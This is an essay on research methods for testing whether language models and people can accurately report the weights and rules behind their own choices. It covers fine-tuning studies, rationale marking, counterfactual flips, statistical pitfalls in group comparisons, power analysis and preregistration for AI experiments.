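1. They made up 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. Each choice involved five attributes, with weights drawn at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.
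2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which means training them further, on 50 of each character's choices. The weights never appeared in the examples.
3. The models made 50 new choices for each character, each in a separate chat, and a logistic regression estimated the weights behind them. These fitted weights correlated with the random ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked.
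4. In other chats, the models reported how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without stating a choice.

The reported weights correlated with the fitted ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also asked the original models, without the extra training, the same questions, and their answers correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. Common sense therefore can't explain the trained models' accuracy. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because the researchers used separate chats.

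Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Training in self-report also raised the correlation for 100 new characters, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The models had received no preferences for these characters and had to rely on their own ideas of, for example, what cereal Jean Valjean would like.

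Reported weights can have a correlation of 0.54 with fitted weights even if the reports contain no information about the weights' sizes. If the weights are spread evenly from −100 to 100, a model that always reported the right sign, but the same size for every weight, would score about 0.87. It would still score about 0.54 if it got the sign right only 81% of the time. Correlating the sizes alone, ignoring signs, would show whether the reports are accurate about size as well as sign.

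It is also unclear whether the models' reports came from introspection, a question *Self-Interpretability* leaves open. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers the alternative explanation that fine-tuning may have stored a fact such as "Macbeth likes low ceilings" alongside the tendency to choose low ceilings. The model could then look up the fact without monitoring its decision.

#### Good choices before good reports

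The result is early, and it comes from two models released in 2024. In October 2026, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the first part of the experiment with Alibaba's open Qwen3 models and tested saved versions, called checkpoints, as training went on. These are the average correlations for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters:

| Checkpoint | Choices against the random weights | Reports against choices |
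|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the first checkpoint, the model already chose well for the characters but could hardly describe the characters' preferences, but by the second it described them accurately, though nobody had trained it to. An experimenter who tested only one checkpoint would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

The delay did not appear when the researchers let the same model reason before answering, or when they trained Google's Gemma-4 models. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose well but never learned to report accurately, and their reports correlated negatively with their choices.

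Atkinson and colleagues also looked for evidence that reports and choices share a cause. They estimated how much each part of the added training contributed to each task, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The similarity averaged 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in models with inaccurate ones. This makes it less likely that the accurate models, as a group, were reporting a separately stored fact. The two groups overlap too much to draw that conclusion about any single model.

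### Why 0.80 and 0.54 can't be compared

It is tempting to conclude that people know their own weights better than GPT-4o does. Plunkett and colleagues make a more favourable comparison: they put the 0.75 that models reached after training in self-report next to the human 0.80 and call the two similar. With the film study's 0.57 as the human figure, the trained models would have beaten people. None of these comparisons is sound, because the two experiments differ in too many ways:

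| | People choosing homes | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Their own | Implanted, for fictional characters |
| Attributes | Nine | Five |
| Correlation | For each person, then averaged | Pooled over all characters |
| Earlier choices | In memory | In separate chats |
| Reports | One session, three question formats | Average of ten reports, one format |

People who report on their own preferences have an advantage, because they can often score well by reporting typical tastes. The weights were random for the models, so the models did not have this advantage. People can also use their memory of past choices, and the observers' figure of 0.63 suggests how much a record of such choices can contribute. Averaging ten reports favours the models, since it removes some random variation.

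With nine attributes, a person may ignore several and get credit for reporting weights near zero. But this was not the main source of people's accuracy. When Morris and colleagues dropped the attributes that people said they had ignored, the average for the first home study was still 0.75.

Pooling can change a correlation completely. Imagine two people and three attributes:

| | Fitted weights | Reported weights | Correlation |
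|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10, 20, 30 | 60, 70, 80 | 1.00 |
| Second person | 60, 70, 80 | 10, 20, 30 | 1.00 |
| Both pooled | All six | All six | −0.81 |

Each person reports the order and spacing of the weights exactly right, so the average correlation is 1. Pooling the same reports makes the correlation negative because the two people use the scale differently. Part of the models' gain from training in self-report could come from learning to use the scale consistently. Atkinson and colleagues averaged over characters instead of pooling, so their 0.83 isn't directly comparable with 0.54 either.

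### A matched version

A fair comparison needs a choice for which both people and models have priorities of their own. Freedman and Toni used a suitable one when they asked models to pick the software that would serve a small team best over five years, given its capability, ease of adoption, reliability and maintainability. The question has no correct answer, and a respondent doesn't need personal tastes to have a view. Freedman and Toni also had the models choose drugs and public policies. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B without implanting any preferences.

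Across the three topics, a regression on earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones, but the attribute a model named as most important matched the regression's top attribute in only 61% of cases. Some of these mismatches involved near-ties. In the quarter of cases where the top two attributes contributed most similarly, the named attribute differed from the regression's in 42% of cases, compared with 11% where one attribute clearly dominated. The matched version should therefore collect all the stated weights, not just the largest.

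Freedman and Toni also checked whether the fitted weights reflect real influences. In 314 cases where the regression's attribute differed from the one the model had named, they removed one of the two from the description and asked the model again. Removing the regression's attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named.

The matched experiment would run as follows:

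1. People and models choose between the same 100 pairs of software, described by the same four attributes.
2. They report each weight on a scale from −100 to 100 and answer the same questions about shortcuts.
3. Half report before making any choices. The other half report afterwards, with a list of their choices in view.
4. Respondents who report first make their choices in a separate session, on another day for people and in new chats for models.
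5. New people and new model chats act as observers. They see a respondent's choices and guess the weights.
6. The experimenter fits the same six models of choice to everyone, calculates a correlation for each respondent, and counts how many choices the reported weights predict.

Step 4 uses separate sessions because a report can affect what a model does next. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that even a general personality questionnaire, with no questions about the behaviour under test, changed models' behaviour later in the same session.

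The most informative result would be how much more accurately respondents describe their own weights than observers do. A task with obvious weights raises both accuracy scores, so the difference between them depends less on the choice of task than either score does.

People could also take the implanted version. Each participant would learn one character's weights from 50 example choices, make new choices for that character, and then report the weights. Because the weights are random, common sense would help participants no more than it helped GPT-4o.

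### Passages marked as decisive

When the decision is about a text, a respondent can state its reasons by marking the words it says it relied on. The experimenter then hides those words and checks whether the decision changes.

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, had four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, mark passages and compared these with passages people had already marked. The tasks included deciding whether a film review was positive or negative and finding signs of forced labour in news articles. At first the models marked about 80% of the words in a review, while people had marked about 30%. Hiding most of a review would change almost any decision, so they asked the models to mark no more words than people had.

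For English reviews, three of the four models agreed moderately well with people about which words mattered (a kappa of 0.53 to 0.60). On forced labour, agreement ranged from almost none to moderate, depending on the type of abuse. The researchers then hid either the words people had marked or the words the model had marked, and measured how far the model's probability of the correct answer fell. The drop was about the same in both cases.

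People were in effect observers of the models, and they did as well as the models themselves. The marked words seem to reflect what any reader would find important in the text, rather than special knowledge of the model's processing.

The experiment doesn't show whether people know which words influenced them, because nobody asked people to judge the altered texts. This is awkward to test because a person who has read a review remembers the hidden words. The experimenter could show the altered reviews to new readers, but that would test whether the marked words influence people in general. To test the same person, the experimenter would have to wait until they had forgotten the review. Both arms also need a version with the same number of randomly chosen words hidden, because hiding any words may make a decision less certain.

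### The smallest change that would flip the answer

A respondent can also describe its rule by saying what change to a case would have changed its answer. For example, a model that rates a patient as high-risk might add that it would have said "low risk" if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. This gives a threshold for that case only, with everything else held fixed.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested such statements in seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI. The models predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four attributes. Each dataset contained every combination of the allowed values, 1,600 for houses. The researchers collected a model's prediction for every combination, so they could find the smallest change that would flip any given answer. They used a new chat to test the change that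 the model itself had suggested.

When the researchers asked only for a change that would flip the prediction, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. In 46% of cases, o3 proposed turning a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million by making it the largest in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often suggested changes too small to flip the prediction. On the income task, the share of suggestions that flipped it fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, only 15% of suggestions were the smallest change that worked.

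Mayne and colleagues checked several explanations for the failures. The reasoning models compared distances between cases almost perfectly, so arithmetic wasn't the cause. Unstable predictions weren't the cause either, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, because 91% of its failed suggestions on the income task also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. In the 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning that the researchers read, the model never tried to predict its own answer to the altered case. Telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

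The study had no human participants. People can't judge 1,600 houses, but the weights fitted to their choices give an estimate of where those choices would flip. In the worked example, the sum is −0.7, so Ines will probably choose B. Light has a weight of 4.0, so A becomes the likelier choice once its light score rises by more than 0.7 / 4.0, or about 0.18. If she says the score would need to rise by 0.4, she overestimates the change needed, and if she says 0.1, she underestimates it.

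Showing her the altered pair once would not reveal this reliably, because she would choose A 71% of the time with the excessive change and still 43% of the time with the insufficient one. A model at temperature 0 gives nearly the same answer every time, so a single retest of it is much more informative. For a fair comparison, the experimenter should score both people and models by how far the change they state is from the change their fitted weights imply.

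## Testing whether the groups differ

Once every respondent has a score, the experimenter can compare the groups. The full title of the colour study ends with such a comparison, "Humans Follow Introspective Rules, VLMs Don't", where VLM means vision-language model. Testing each group separately and finding a significant effect in models but not in people isn't enough to support a claim like this, because those two results don't show that the groups differ.

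A model might be 10 points less faithful on familiar objects than on plain shapes, and people 4 points less faithful, each with a standard error of 4 points. The model's drop is significant (*p* = 0.01) and people's is not (*p* = 0.32). But the two drops differ by only 6 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points. A direct test of the difference gives *p* = 0.29, so these data don't show that the model's drop is larger than people's.

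Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, stress that the problem isn't limited to results just either side of 0.05. A later blog post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), compares *p* = 0.005, which most researchers consider strong evidence, with *p* = 0.2, which most would ignore. If the two results come from identical experiments, the difference between them is only about 1.1 times its standard error.

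Comparing the significance levels of two effects, instead of testing the difference between them, is a common mistake. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles from leading journals and found 157 in which researchers had reason to compare two effects. Of these, 78 tested the difference directly and 79 compared significance levels at least once. In about a third of the 79, the missing test would clearly have been significant.

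The colour study has the same weakness. In the matched-density comparison, all five models were less faithful on familiar objects than on shapes, while people were 2 points more faithful on objects, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Nemitz and colleagues report no test of the difference between people and models. A test would hardly matter for four of the models, which differ from people by 27 to 34 points. But Claude Opus 4.6 differs by 7.1 points, which is significant only if the standard error is below about 3.6 points.

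### Why compare gaps instead of overall rates

Call a group's faithfulness on familiar objects minus its faithfulness on shapes its object gap. Comparing object gaps is often safer than comparing overall rates, because many mismatches between the human and model sessions affect objects and shapes equally. In this invented example, people are 10 points less faithful when they have to remember their rule:

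| | Shapes | Objects | Overall | Object gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who can see their rule | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| People who rely on memory | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Model | 80% | 60% | 70% | −20 |

Forgetting cuts people's overall lead over the model from 15 points to 5, but the object gaps still differ by 20 points. A general tendency to state thresholds that are too high would also leave that 20-point difference unchanged if it lowered scores equally on both kinds of drawing.

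A mismatch that affects only one kind of drawing does not cancel out. For example, models answered the colour question without buttons. This may have misled them more on familiar objects, creating an object gap in models alone. The extra lines in the objects could do the same if they confuse models more than people.

Careless answers are also a problem because they shrink the gap, which can make people look less affected by expectations than they are. If 10% of people's answers are random clicks between the colour and white, a true object gap of −10 points will appear as −9.

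The measurement scale can also create a difference between the groups. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate this with a 100-kilometre drive. Driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h. The same problem can arise when faithfulness is near 100%. If people drop from 98% to 95% and a model drops from 80% to 61%, people lose 3 points and the model loses 19, but the odds of a faithful answer fall by a factor of about 2.6 for both groups.

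If people are truly more faithful on objects and models are less faithful, those differences will run in opposite directions whether we use percentages, odds or any other measure that keeps scores in the same order. It therefore matters whether people's 2-point gap is really positive or a small drop hidden by noise.

### What counts as one observation

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes repeated answers in new chats as draws from one model's range of possible outputs. A thousand calls to GPT-5 therefore can't be counted as a thousand participants. They can show precisely what GPT-5 does with a prompt, but not what other models would do.

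In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, the psychologist Lin (2025) distinguishes the unit of observation, a single response, from the experimental unit, the smallest thing the researcher samples or manipulates independently. The experimental unit is the prompt when the researcher compares prompts within one model, and the model when the researcher compares kinds of model.

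The design effect, a formula from survey research that *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, shows how much repeated answers are worth:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of answers in each cluster, such as all the answers about one drawing, and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same cluster. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Ten calls for each of 100 drawings produce 1,000 answers. If the model nearly always repeats itself, so that ρ is 0.9, the design effect is 9.1 and the 1,000 answers give as much information as about 110 independent ones.

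Even careful researchers can apply their unit of analysis inconsistently. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses groups of related prompts as its unit, because counting every row of one measurement would inflate the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. Yet one of its analyses still counts 195 prompts separately, although they belong to only 75 groups.

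The colour study samples four things, and each limits a different conclusion:

| What the researchers sampled | Number | What the number limits |
|---|---|---|
| People | 173 | Claims about other people |
| Outline drawings | 220 objects, 25 shapes | Claims about other objects and shapes |
| Prompts for models | 4 | Claims about other ways of asking |
| Models | 5, from three companies | Claims about vision-language models in general |

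Each of the 25 shapes appears in nine colours and at thirteen levels of coverage, so it is easy to overlook how few shapes there are. Suppose a model's faithfulness varies between shapes with a standard deviation of 20 points. Its average across shapes then has a standard error of 20 / √25, or 4 points, no matter how often the researchers query it. With that much variation, the 7.1-point difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and people would not be significant.

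Five models are too few to support a claim about models in general. Lin suggests using at least 20 models to estimate how much models vary, and treating results from fewer than five as a description of those models only. According to *GYROval*, tests that treat 11 to 20 models as the sample produce false positives 8–12% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

In the colour study's main plot of decisions, the error bars for models show variation across four prompts, and those for people show variation between stating the rule first and last. Neither shows how much the results would change with other people or drawings, so the error bars don't establish whether the groups differ either.

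### One regression for both groups

A mixed-effects logistic regression can test the difference between object gaps while allowing for repeated answers from the same person and to the same drawing. It is best to fit it to people and one AI model at a time:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>*M* + β<sub>2</sub>*O* + β<sub>3</sub>*MO* + *u*<sub>i</sub> + *w*<sub>i</sub>*O* + *v*<sub>j</sub> + *x*<sub>j</sub>*M*

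*P* is the probability that the answer in session *i* to drawing *j* is faithful. A session is one person's survey, or one chat in which the AI model judges the same series of drawings. *M* is 1 for the AI model and 0 for people, and *O* is 1 for familiar objects and 0 for shapes. The last column uses the invented scores above, with people able to see their rule:

| Term | What it estimates | Value |
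|---|---|---|
| β<sub>0</sub> | People's log-odds of being faithful on shapes | 1.73 |
| β<sub>1</sub> | How the AI model differs from people on shapes | −0.35 |
| β<sub>2</sub> | People's object gap | 0 |
| β<sub>3</sub> | How the AI model's object gap differs from people's | −0.98 |
| *u*<sub>i</sub>, *w*<sub>i</sub> | How one session differs from its group's average, in general and in its object gap | Varies |
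| *v*<sub>j</sub>, *x*<sub>j</sub> | How one drawing differs from others of its kind, for everyone and for the AI model in particular | Varies |

A claim such as "expectations affect models more than people" requires a test of β<sub>3</sub>. A value of −0.98 means that the AI model's odds of a faithful answer on objects are 2.7 times lower than they would be if switching from shapes to objects changed its odds by the same factor as people's.

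The *w*<sub>i</sub> term allows for people differing in their object gaps. Without it, the regression treats 39 answers from one person as 39 separate pieces of evidence about people's average gap, which makes the interval too narrow. The experimenter should also add separate coverage terms for each group, because people and models break their rules at different levels of coverage. Four prompts are too few to estimate how much prompts vary, so it is better to report β<sub>3</sub> for each prompt.

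If an AI model sees each drawing in a new chat, it has no sessions, so *u*<sub>i</sub> and *w*<sub>i</sub> apply only to people. The results should appear in percentage points as well as log-odds, since the groups can differ on one scale but not the other.

A simpler check is possible because people and models judged the same 3,003 images. Each of the 173 people judged 90 images, so every image has about five human answers. The experimenter can subtract people's faithfulness from the AI model's on each image, then compare the average difference for objects with that for shapes. Lin recommends comparing groups item by item in this way because it removes differences in difficulty between items. The standard errors must allow for several images sharing one outline. The check doesn't account for each person judging many images, so the final result should come from the regression.

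### Supporting a claim of no effect in people

Nemitz and colleagues take people's small, non-significant object gap as confirmation that line density "does not affect human faithfulness at all". A non-significant result can't confirm that, because a study with few or noisy data will miss real effects too. An equivalence test can support a more modest claim: that any effect is smaller than a margin Δ chosen in advance. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, explains the usual method, which consists of two one-sided tests. For an average object gap *G* with standard error *SE*, they are:

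*t*<sub>L</sub> = (*G* + Δ) / *SE*

*t*<sub>U</sub> = (*G* − Δ) / *SE*

If *t*<sub>L</sub> is significantly above zero and *t*<sub>U</sub> is significantly below it, the data rule out gaps as large as Δ in either direction. With a 5% error rate for each test, both tests are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −Δ and Δ.

The colour study's gap was 2 points. If the equivalence margin is 5 points and the standard error is 1.5, the 90% interval runs from −0.5 to 4.5, and the test supports equivalence. If the standard error is 2, the interval runs from −1.3 to 5.3, and the result is inconclusive. Both intervals include zero, so the published description is consistent with either result.

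Researchers should justify the margin they choose. The textbook chapter describes how Burriss and colleagues tested the theory that women's faces redden during the fertile phase to attract men. The faces did redden, but by less than men can see, so the effect was too small to support the theory. In the colour study, the smallest object gap that the researchers count as an effect in a model is Claude Opus 4.6's 5.1 points, which is a natural limit for the margin. But with a margin of 5 points, people could have nearly the same gap and still count as unaffected, so half of that, 2.5 points, is more convincing.

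A smaller margin requires more people. If individual object gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points and the true average is zero, a test with a margin of 2.5 points needs about 175 people to have a 90% chance of supporting equivalence (90% power). If the true average is 2 points, the same test needs about 2,500 people even for 80% power.

A one-sided test avoids this difficulty. To show that people don't share the models' bias, the experimenter only has to rule out a drop in faithfulness of 2.5 points or more on familiar objects. It doesn't matter if people are slightly more faithful on those objects.

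### The power of the human order effect

People who stated their rule first gave higher thresholds than those who stated it last, by 0.38 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each condition needs

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.38² ≈ 109 people.

The colour study had 173 people, or about 86 per condition. The expected test statistic is 0.38 × √(86.5 / 2) = 2.5, which exceeds the critical value of 1.96 by 0.54. The chance of a significant result is therefore about 70%. With the 147 people who seem to have been in the published test, the chance is about 63%.

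By the usual 80% standard, the study is not well powered, although Nemitz and colleagues call the pattern "well-powered and stable" in an appendix. The calculated power is also probably too high, because it assumes that the observed difference is the true one, and studies that reach significance tend to overestimate effects. If the true difference is 0.25 standard deviations, a study with 173 people would detect it only 38% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference in stated thresholds runs from about 1 to 15 points, so the order of questions could have almost no effect or a large one.

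They claim that stated thresholds are about twice as high as observed ones and that this ratio is stable. Their evidence is that the rule-first average is significantly above 50% and significantly above the rule-last average. Both tests use only stated thresholds, so neither can show that the ratio is stable. That would take a confidence interval for the ratio, calculated from each person's stated and observed thresholds.

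### Many tests on the same people

Nemitz and colleagues also compared how often the rule-first and rule-last groups named the colour. They ran a separate test at each level of coverage, for each kind of drawing and for all drawings together. Of the 44 tests that gave a result, 19 have *p* below 0.05, without correction for the number of tests. If the order of questions had no effect, we would expect about two such results.

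Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 / 44, the next with 0.05 / 43, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. After this correction, 14 of the 19 remain significant, so the number of tests is not the main problem.

More seriously, the tests use the wrong unit of observation. They treat every answer as independent, but the researchers assigned people to an order, and each person gave about seven answers per level across all drawings. Someone with a low threshold will call most 30% drawings coloured, while someone with a high threshold will call most of them white, so each person's answers at a given level are strongly correlated. If this correlation, ρ, is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4, which halves the test statistic. The strongest result for all drawings then changes from *z* = −5.9 to *z* = −2.95 (*p* = 0.003). After similar adjustments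 to the other tests, none of the 44 remains significant after Holm's correction.

The effect may still be real, because the rule-first group named the colour less often at every coverage level from 5% to 50%. But the same people produced the results at every level, so those results aren't independent. A better analysis would calculate each person's share of colour answers between 5% and 55% coverage, then compare the two groups with a single test.

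### A preregistration template

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect data. Preregistration matters especially for the model arm because a researcher can rerun a model with a new prompt in minutes and keep the version that differs most from people. The colour study's human arm, by contrast, cost about £1,000 to run.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much such choices can change a result. She tested whether an irrelevant number pulls models' estimates towards it (anchoring). She combined nine models, three system prompts and several other reasonable choices into 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some versions showed stronger anchoring than people usually do, some showed none, and some showed the reverse effect.

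Vaccaro argues that cheap reruns make preregistration more necessary, in reply to critics who say it has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Publishing the code doesn't replace preregistration, because the final code doesn't reveal which prompts the researchers tried and dropped. In her template, she therefore asks how many prompts and models they tested beforehand.

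A researcher could still find a prompt that gives the result they want and preregister it afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose testing the first suitable model released after registration, because nobody could have tuned a prompt for it. They tried this on two tasks with no real effect, such as detecting AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020. Across 20 models, about 73% of the setups that produced a false effect in one model failed to do so in the next. In their preregistered test, six of seven such setups failed to reproduce the false effect, so the method reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

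For a matched version of the colour study, the registration could read as follows:

| Item | What to register |
|---|---|
| Earlier testing | Every model and prompt tried so far, and the number of versions dropped |
| AI model | The first model released after registration that accepts images and meets a stated price limit; exact version, date and settings |
| Matched conditions | Same wording, answer buttons and series of drawings; everyone can see their own rule while answering; half state it before the drawings and half after |
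| Drawings | 100 familiar objects and 100 plain shapes, at fixed levels of coverage |
| Human sample | 300 people after exclusions, 150 per order; recruit 320 |
| Model sample | One session for each human session, with the same drawings in the same order |
| Exclusions in both arms | Sessions that fail a separate attention item; never answers about colour |
| Invalid model replies | One rerun with identical settings, then drop; move to the next eligible model if more than 5% remain invalid |
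| Primary score | Share of decisions that match the respondent's own stated threshold, averaged equally over coverage levels |
| Primary test | Difference between the AI model's object gap and people's, from the regression, converted to percentage points |
| Other analyses | Scores against observed thresholds and against respondents' own estimates of coverage, labelled exploratory |

With 150 people per order, the study has about 90% power to detect an order effect of 0.38 standard deviations. With all 300 people, it has at least that much power to rule out a human drop of 2.5 points on objects, if the true average gap is zero and individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 15 points or less. Using 100 shapes gives a more precise estimate of the AI model's object gap than the colour study's 25 could. A simulation with pilot data should check whether 100 shapes are enough.

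Each hypothesis needs a result that would count against it. The limits below refer to the limits of the 90% confidence interval. Any result that meets neither condition is inconclusive.

| Hypothesis | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model's object gap is at least 5 points worse than people's | Upper limit of the difference (AI model minus people) is below −5 | Lower limit is above −5 |
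| People are less than 2.5 points worse on objects than on shapes | Lower limit of their object gap is above −2.5 | Upper limit is below −2.5 |
| People state a higher threshold before the drawings than after | Lower limit of the difference (before minus after) is above 0 | Upper limit is below 8 points, the difference in the colour study |
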